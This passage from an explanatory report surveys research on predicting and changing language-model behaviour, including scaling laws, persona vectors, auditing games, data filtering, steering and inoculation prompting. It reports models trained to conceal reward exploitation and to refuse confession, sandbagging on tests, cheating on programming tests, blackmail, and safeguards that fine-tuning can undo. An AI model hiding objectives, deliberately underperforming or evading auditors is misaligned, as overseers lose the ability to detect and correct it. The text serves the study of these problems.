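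Predicting behaviour from a mechanism is also harder when the mechanism is only partly known. Huang and colleagues' method had little advantage on exam questions from many subjects, where the known mechanism covered little more than how the model handles multiple choice. On familiar questions, the method scored 0.785, while the model's confidence scored 0.810. Most questions people ask a chatbot are more like these exam questions than like comparing prices.

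### Before training

Before training there is no finished mechanism to inspect, so a forecast has to rely on the training plan, the data and earlier models. The best forecasts are of loss. Researchers train a series of small models and fit a curve, known as a *scaling law*, such as

loss ≈ floor + k × (computing used)^(−a)

As an invented example, suppose the loss has a floor of 1 and training runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing end with losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. The part above the floor shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computing, so the forecast for 1,000 units is about 2.02. Companies use such curves to plan training runs and to notice early when one is going wrong, as Biderman and colleagues point out. But the curve predicts the average loss over all the text, and two models with the same loss can behave very differently.

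Forecasts of particular behaviours are less developed. Biderman and colleagues report that partly trained versions of a model are better predictors of what it will have memorised by the end of training than smaller, fully trained models are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method in which researchers fine-tune small models on a task and measure how much earlier the ability appears. They can then use this trend to predict whether the ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing. According to the survey, however, nearly all evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective. Researchers usually study the finished mechanism first, so they already know what to look for when they find traces of it in earlier versions of the same model.

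Forecasts can also combine information about the data with information about the model. Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and others did this in 2025 with *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activity that each correspond to a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait, by comparing two groups of responses:

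persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Researchers can then *project* a training example onto the vector, which measures how far the model's activity on that example points in the trait's direction. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, which average (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for others. The vector is the difference, (2, 0), so the projection is simply the first number. A training answer with activity (4, 2) has a projection of 4, and one with activity (1, 5) has a projection of 1. Training on many answers like the first is more likely to make the model flatter users than training on many like the second.

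Chen and the other researchers found that changes in a model's character during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along the vector for the matching trait. By projecting the training data onto the vector before fine-tuning, they could identify both whole datasets and individual examples that would encourage the trait. They also tried *preventative steering*, which pushes the model's activity along the vector during fine-tuning. This limited how much of the trait the model acquired, perhaps because the weights no longer had to change to produce it. Because the researchers intervened on the vector, this result is better evidence than the correlation that the vector plays a part in acquiring the trait.

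A persona vector can predict only traits that someone has thought to describe. Using one also requires access to the model's internal activity, though not necessarily in the final version. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that directions taken from early in pretraining could still steer the model after later training.

Forecasters can also do fairly well by reading the data without looking inside the model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. A forecaster had to predict whether training a model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. The test used the five most capable models, with datasets the forecaster had not seen before.

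Leading AI models did badly when simply asked for a forecast, with AUROC scores from 0.48 to 0.65. Models that forecast the effect of training on themselves did worse than chance. A more structured method scored 0.801. An AI model reads the dataset and rates how strongly the data encourages a given misbehaviour and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour in general. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how common that misbehaviour was in earlier experiments and how often the model being trained already showed it.

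The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or the kind of misbehaviour, which favours data explanations for this kind of forecast. The formula relied almost entirely on one of its two ratings of the data, the rating for breadth. That fits the idea that a general bad character spreads from narrow training, but the forecaster doesn't need to know how it spreads. Information from inside the model might improve such forecasts, since Zhang and colleagues could partly predict misaligned answers from a model's activity before fine-tuning. A score of 0.801 still leaves many errors. The structured method was right 69.7% of the time on a test set where half the cases became worse.

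### Hidden behaviour

A developer who trained a model may not know everything it has learned, and an outside auditor usually knows less. Researchers study this problem with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden property and another group tries to discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others held a game with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward, much like the model that answered "Chocolate", and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

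Four teams are too few to show which kind of evidence works best, and people can't repeat a blind search once they know the secret. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges similar limits in a game about *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. That game had ten models and one team of auditors, and the researchers explored several promising techniques only after the auditors had learned the answers.

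Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that could start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from invented reports that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

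The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. It succeeded if any guess was right:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many invented user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
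| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second AI model to write varied prompts, and they need no access to the audited model's internals. They work partly because a model's outputs can reveal what it was trained on, even if the training data isn't available. For example, some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary questions rarely exposed this. But when the tool made a model write the *user's* side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which was a clue about its training data. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism.

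Tools for examining internal activity helped mainly with models that had learned from reports and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On those models, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Against the stronger kind, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The agent discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with either of two prompting tools.

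Finding relevant evidence was often easier than interpreting it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have learned more from the same evidence, so these results don't establish a limit on what internal mechanisms can reveal. They also don't show how useful training data would be, since none of the 13 sets of tools included it.

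Another weakness of the scoring is that the agent lost nothing by making false accusations, since every model had a secret and the agent had ten guesses. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on models with no planted secret. When the prompt forbade the models to deny having goals, the auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of attempts that an ordinary Llama model had no hidden quirk. It typically reported an invented goal of maximising user engagement. Under two other prompts, it was right about half the time.

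### Behaviour that nobody planted

A planted secret may also be easier to find than a habit that arises by itself. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In 21% of cases, it identified a secret word that the other model had learned not to reveal, compared with 4% for the best rival interpretability method. One successful strategy for finding such words is to look for concepts that are active in the model but not mentioned in the prompt. This strategy could miss an ordinary mistake, which may involve only concepts that are already in the prompt.

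In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested such tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that produced random whole numbers from 2 to 11, saying in 26 of 30 attempts that the range was 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the misleading names were a triggering cause of the error.

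Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked another AI model to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a third tool that describes a model's internal activity in words than with the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. The third tool's descriptions included an explicit statement of the link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

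This is a serious problem for methods that only read a model's activity. It counts less against mechanistic explanations in general, because the researchers deliberately excluded patching and steering. Using either would have come close to running the experiment that the AI model was supposed to predict. Huang and colleagues' method, which did well, depends on such an intervention.

### Is prediction enough?

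Even if a good explanation should support predictions, Biderman and colleagues argue that someone could predict a property of models without understanding what produces it, by fitting a curve to past training runs. Simon and colleagues list scaling laws alongside Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them by gravity.

Scaling laws let us answer some of Woodward's what-if questions, such as roughly what the loss would have been with ten times the compute. They therefore help to explain why a large model has a lower loss than a small one. They don't explain why the loss above the floor falls by a fifth, rather than by half, with each tenfold increase in compute.

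The attention heads that Li and colleagues studied illustrate how something can predict a network's behaviour without explaining what would change it. Someone who found one of the heads that work against the nesting rule could correctly predict that the network, left alone, would probably follow the rule. But if they disabled the head to stop the network from following the rule, the network would follow it more.

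Li and colleagues are content with this. They take an *instrumentalist* view, on which a scientific theory only has to predict what we can observe. A *realist* also wants the parts in the theory to exist and to work as described. Instrumentalism seems good enough for deciding whether to trust a network with new strings, but not for explaining why the network follows the rule, since these heads make it less likely to follow it.

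Even an instrumentalist should also test an explanation on unfamiliar data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that might choose a word's gender by relying on a person's profession or by representing gender directly. Researchers can reproduce the evidence for both accounts, so they can decide between them only by testing where their predictions differ on new kinds of sentence.

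An explanation can also be true without having made the outcome predictable. In 1862, Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that a moth with a long enough tongue pollinated it, and naturalists found one more than four decades later. Biderman and colleagues use the case to show how much a good theory can predict. Darwin could make such a specific prediction because hardly any other kind of animal could have reached the nectar.

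OpenAI's account of the goblins leaves many more possibilities open. A reward for sounding playful and nerdy could have encouraged puns, dragons or physics jokes as easily as goblins. Even someone who knew that the reward favoured goblins might have expected them to appear mostly under the Nerdy personality, as a similar habit did when Zhao and colleagues trained a small model under a playful prompt. The reward still explains why the habit grew, but before training it would have justified predicting only that the model might pick up some whimsical habit.

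## Which explanations help to change what a model does?

An explanation that would have predicted little can still help people change a model's behaviour. For instance, once OpenAI's staff had found the reward behind the goblins, they knew what to remove from later training. Other true explanations are less useful, either because nobody can change the cause any longer or because changing it damages too much else.

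### Leaving knowledge out of training

The most direct way to act on a cause in the training data is to remove that data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one on ordinary text and the others on filtered text. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, 8% to 9% of all documents. A gentler version passed such documents to a small classifier in the last stage of training and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing that training required.

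The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They scored far lower on the two tests about the hazardous material, and no better than chance on one of them.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering pretraining data with *circuit breaking*, which developers apply after pretraining to train a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text and leave its other activity unchanged. The two methods worked about equally well at first. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon undid the circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge. Even when the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing material, the filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the methods applied after pretraining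 could withstand.

Circuit breaking probably hides knowledge that is still in the weights. If a model recovers hazardous facts after training on unrelated articles, it is very unlikely to have learned them from those articles. Relearning speed is therefore another way to tell whether a model never learned a fact or only failed to produce it.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if a model could search the web. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence the researchers tried withstood further training combined with such information in the prompt. They admit that 10,000 steps of further training is not very many, although collecting suitable text may be harder for an attacker than running the training. Their tests measured factual knowledge in fairly small models, not the ability to do harm.

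Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing habits. O'Brien and colleagues point to other work in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a precise fact comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge. Tice and colleagues' results fit this fairly well, since adding good examples improved their models' choices much more than filtering out text about AI did. Anthropic also reduced Claude's blackmail by adding text rather than removing it.

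Adding text is not always better, however. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on documents containing false biology, hoping to make the true facts even harder to learn. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the hazardous material. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well on the tests.

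### Finding a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing which layers of a model store a fact helps in choosing which layers to edit to change it. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers.

They located facts by *causal tracing*. In one of their examples, a model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent the words "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers, leave the noise in place elsewhere, and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

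tracing effect = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

For instance, if restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.47, the effect would be 0.469 / 0.922, or about 0.51. A large effect suggests that the restored layers carry much of the information the model needs.

Next, the researchers edited 652 facts with ROME, a method that rewrites weights in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Contrary to expectation, editing did not work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across the layers they tried, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

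These percentages slightly overstate the result, because ROME worked almost perfectly in every layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

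Tracing may fail to show where to edit a model because each layer adds to what earlier layers have computed, so an edit in one layer can outweigh information from another. Suppose that layer 17 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". An edit that adds 5 to the score for "Rome" will change the answer whether it is in layer 6 or layer 20. Tracing would correctly identify layer 17 as the source of "Seattle", but it would not show where to add "Rome". Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions, and that failure at one does not refute the other.

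### Does successful control prove an explanation?

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence of where a model represents something. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how badly this inference can go wrong. It starts from earlier work that used probes to find the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple intervention on those heads made the model more truthful, and the same intervention on randomly chosen heads had much less effect. This difference looks like strong evidence that the 16 heads are special.

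Wang and Veitch then used training to search for the best edit to any given set of heads. The best edits to 16 random heads often worked as well as the best edits to the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning all the attention layers. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For five of these, editing that head alone was enough, though none of the five had stood out in the probes. The selected heads had looked special mainly because the simple intervention worked well on them.

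This undermines claims about *where* a model represents truthfulness more than claims about which pattern of activity represents it. When Vetter and colleagues steered models with randomly chosen features, they almost never caused misalignment, so the features they had selected did matter. The swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also better evidence than an edit like Wang and Veitch's, because Lindsey and colleagues used features that were active when the model read about Oakland and did not search for whatever change would produce "Sacramento". A search with enough freedom can create a new route to an answer, which tells us little about the route the model normally takes.

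Developers often control a model's behaviour without explaining it. Biderman and colleagues recall that Google Photos once labelled Black people as apes. After years of failed repairs, Google stopped the product from recognising primates at all. This prevented the offensive labels and required no explanation of the mistake, but the product lost an ability it should have had.

### Steering with features

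The features that researchers find inside models seem to offer finer control, because one can strengthen or weaken a single concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this approach with simpler ones on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. In one test, each method had to detect whether a concept was present in a text. In the other, it had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated requests. Another AI model graded the answers from 0 to 2 for including the concept (*a*), following the request (*b*) and fluency (*c*), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

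score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

An answer graded 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and an answer with any grade of zero scores zero. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the request therefore scores zero.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering the model (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
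| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen for good detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to mention a concept worked far better than changing its internal activity. The gap was wider in the larger model, which followed instructions better but was no easier to steer with features. With every method, stronger steering made the models worse at following the user's request.

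The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method but was the worst of the methods shown here at steering the model. A probe can detect a concept from any pattern that occurs with it, including patterns that have no effect on the model's answers. Strengthening one of those patterns would not steer the model.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had also hoped that sparse autoencoders would be useful in practice. In 2025 they reported a test of methods for detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways that had not appeared in training. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. Single sparse autoencoder features did much worse, and combinations of about 20 features worked well on familiar requests but were less reliable on new kinds. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still found them useful for exploring data. For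 example, it had used them to discover that the harmful and harmless requests in the training set differed in formatting, which a probe could have used to tell them apart.

Later work has weakened the case against features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that many features in AxBench had the wrong labels. They relabelled features by finding ones that were active on Stack Exchange posts that users had given a particular tag, such as "baseball". Steering with these features scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA on several forums, although prompting was still better.

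The comparison isn't quite fair, because the LoRA figure came from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so they may be simpler, which could explain part of the improvement. But Jørgensen and Hansen also separately measured how well each answer included the concept, and on that measure steering came close to prompting. This is good evidence that the features often affected the concepts in their new labels, and that poor labels caused some of the earlier failures.

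Better labels can't help if the autoencoder has missed the features that matter. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known.

Even a correctly identified mechanism can be a poor way to control a model. The model may have another route to the same output, as Haiku seems to have between Dallas and Austin, so weakening one route changes little. The component may also be involved in other tasks, and changing it strongly enough to have an effect makes the model worse at them. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled" damage, and think this makes it less useful in products than in research. An instruction in the prompt avoids much of this damage because developers have trained the whole network to respond to instructions.

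The component that changed most is not necessarily the best one to adjust, either. Vetter and colleagues ranked features by how much their activity rose when fine-tuning made a model misaligned. A feature's rank did not predict how effectively steering with it caused misalignment, and only 20% of the features they tested could cause it at all.

### Changing what training has to learn

Developers can also leave flawed examples in the training data and change what the model learns from them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, researchers fine-tune the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

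In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions, half with answers in Spanish and half with answers in French. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40% of the time. The researchers then trained a new model on the same answers, but put "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples. In tests without that instruction, the new model never answered in Spanish.

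The instruction probably works by making the trait more predictable. If the model already gives a token a high probability, p, training on that token has little effect on the weights, because the gradient shrinks with 1 − p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The factor 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so the word has only about a twentieth of the effect on the weights. If the model can already follow an instruction to speak Spanish, training with that instruction should therefore do little to make it speak Spanish in general.

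Two further experiments support this account. In the first, a prompt with similar wording that did not mention the unwanted behaviour had no protective effect. In the second, the researchers taught a small model to answer in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob and in capital letters when the prompt called it Alice. Prompts that relied on such associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned the associations.

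The method also prevented most emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated broad misbehaviour in models fine-tuned on insecure code, examples of cheating, or unpopular aesthetic tastes. The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset and did about as well as other models on general tests. But in a simpler experiment, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it worse at learning a habit the researchers wanted, writing in capital letters.

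Inoculation may hide a trait more than it prevents it. The prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misbehaviour in the inoculated models, although the researchers had not used it in training and it does not ask for anything evil. Dubiński and colleagues similarly found that questions about preparing for a class brought out misalignment in models trained on the teaching version of the insecure code. A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could easily miss this misbehaviour.

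Strictly speaking, the added instruction also changes the data, so inoculation acts on a data cause as well as an optimisation cause. But the instruction leaves all the flawed answers in place and changes which solution training reaches most easily, so a search for bad examples would not reveal why one model misbehaves and the other does not.

In *concept ablation fine-tuning*, a method from Casademunt and colleagues, researchers identify the directions in a model's activity that represent an unwanted concept and remove them throughout fine-tuning, so that training can't lower the loss by relying on them. In Nadaf's experiment on bad advice, intervening on the mechanism in this way worked much better during fine-tuning than afterwards. Removing the directions during fine-tuning left no misaligned answers, whereas removing the same directions afterwards eliminated only about a third of the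 misalignment.

Ablation can also block too much. Nadaf's model did not learn to give bad advice even in the field it was trained on, whereas the inoculated models kept their narrow habits. This did no harm in Nadaf's case, but a developer might lose a useful skill if it depended on the ablated directions.

Ablation, inoculation and preventative steering with persona vectors could all work by reducing how much the training objective would improve if the unwanted trait were strengthened in the weights. This could be true even though ablation removes the trait during training, while inoculation asks the model for it and preventative steering supplies it. The success of one of these methods therefore shows that training would otherwise have made a change that the method discouraged, but not whether a model misbehaves because it has too much of some feature or too little of another.

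### Who can act, and when?

Training data affects a trained model's behaviour only through its weights, so deleting a set of goblin stories today will not affect a model that has already trained on them. People can change remote causes, such as training data, only before or during training, but they can change a finished model's mechanisms or its prompt at any time.

| Intervention | When | What it requires | Main drawback | How long it lasts |
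|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Before pretraining | The data, and enough computing to train a new model | Removes some harmless text | Through up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material |
| Inoculation prompt | Before fine-tuning | The fine-tuning data | Can weaken wanted habits | Some later prompts bring the trait back |
| Concept ablation | During fine-tuning | The fine-tuning data and the weights | Can block wanted learning | Until later training changes the weights |
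| Circuit breaking | After pretraining | The weights, with harmful and harmless examples | Leaves the knowledge in place | Harmless fine-tuning can undo it |
| Steering | While the model runs | Access to internal activity | Makes the model worse at following requests | Only while someone applies it |
| Instruction in the prompt | While the model runs | Control of the prompt | Users can sometimes get round it | Only while it is in the prompt |

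The easiest interventions tend to be the least durable. OpenAI didn't need to train anything to tell Codex not to mention goblins, but the instruction has to be included in every conversation. Filtering pretraining data has a lasting effect, but a company that finds a problem in a finished model would have to train a new one from scratch to fix it this way.

Which explanations are useful often depends on what access people have to the model. Companies that release open models such as Gemma and Qwen publish the weights but usually not the full training data. Outsiders can trace circuits in these models, steer them and fine-tune them, but they can't remove a document from pretraining, even if they know it caused a behaviour. With a closed model, customers usually can't see the weights either, but some can fine-tune the model by submitting their own training examples to the company. The GPT-4.1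 experiments with inoculation used such a service, so their method doesn't require access to the model's internals.

The durability of a repair matters most when a company publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can stop steering the model, leave out a protective instruction or fine-tune away a safeguard, and the company can't recall the copies. This is a strong reason to filter hazardous knowledge out of an open model's pretraining data, even though cheaper methods do about as well in initial tests. A company that keeps its weights private still controls the system prompt and any steering, so it can rely more on temporary repairs.

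A temporary repair to one model does not fix its successor. Mechanistic explanations may not transfer to the successor, because its features and circuits can differ. A feature that worked well for steering the old model may have no exact counterpart in the new one. Explanations based on data or rewards are often the most useful for training the successor, although they help little with repairing a finished model.
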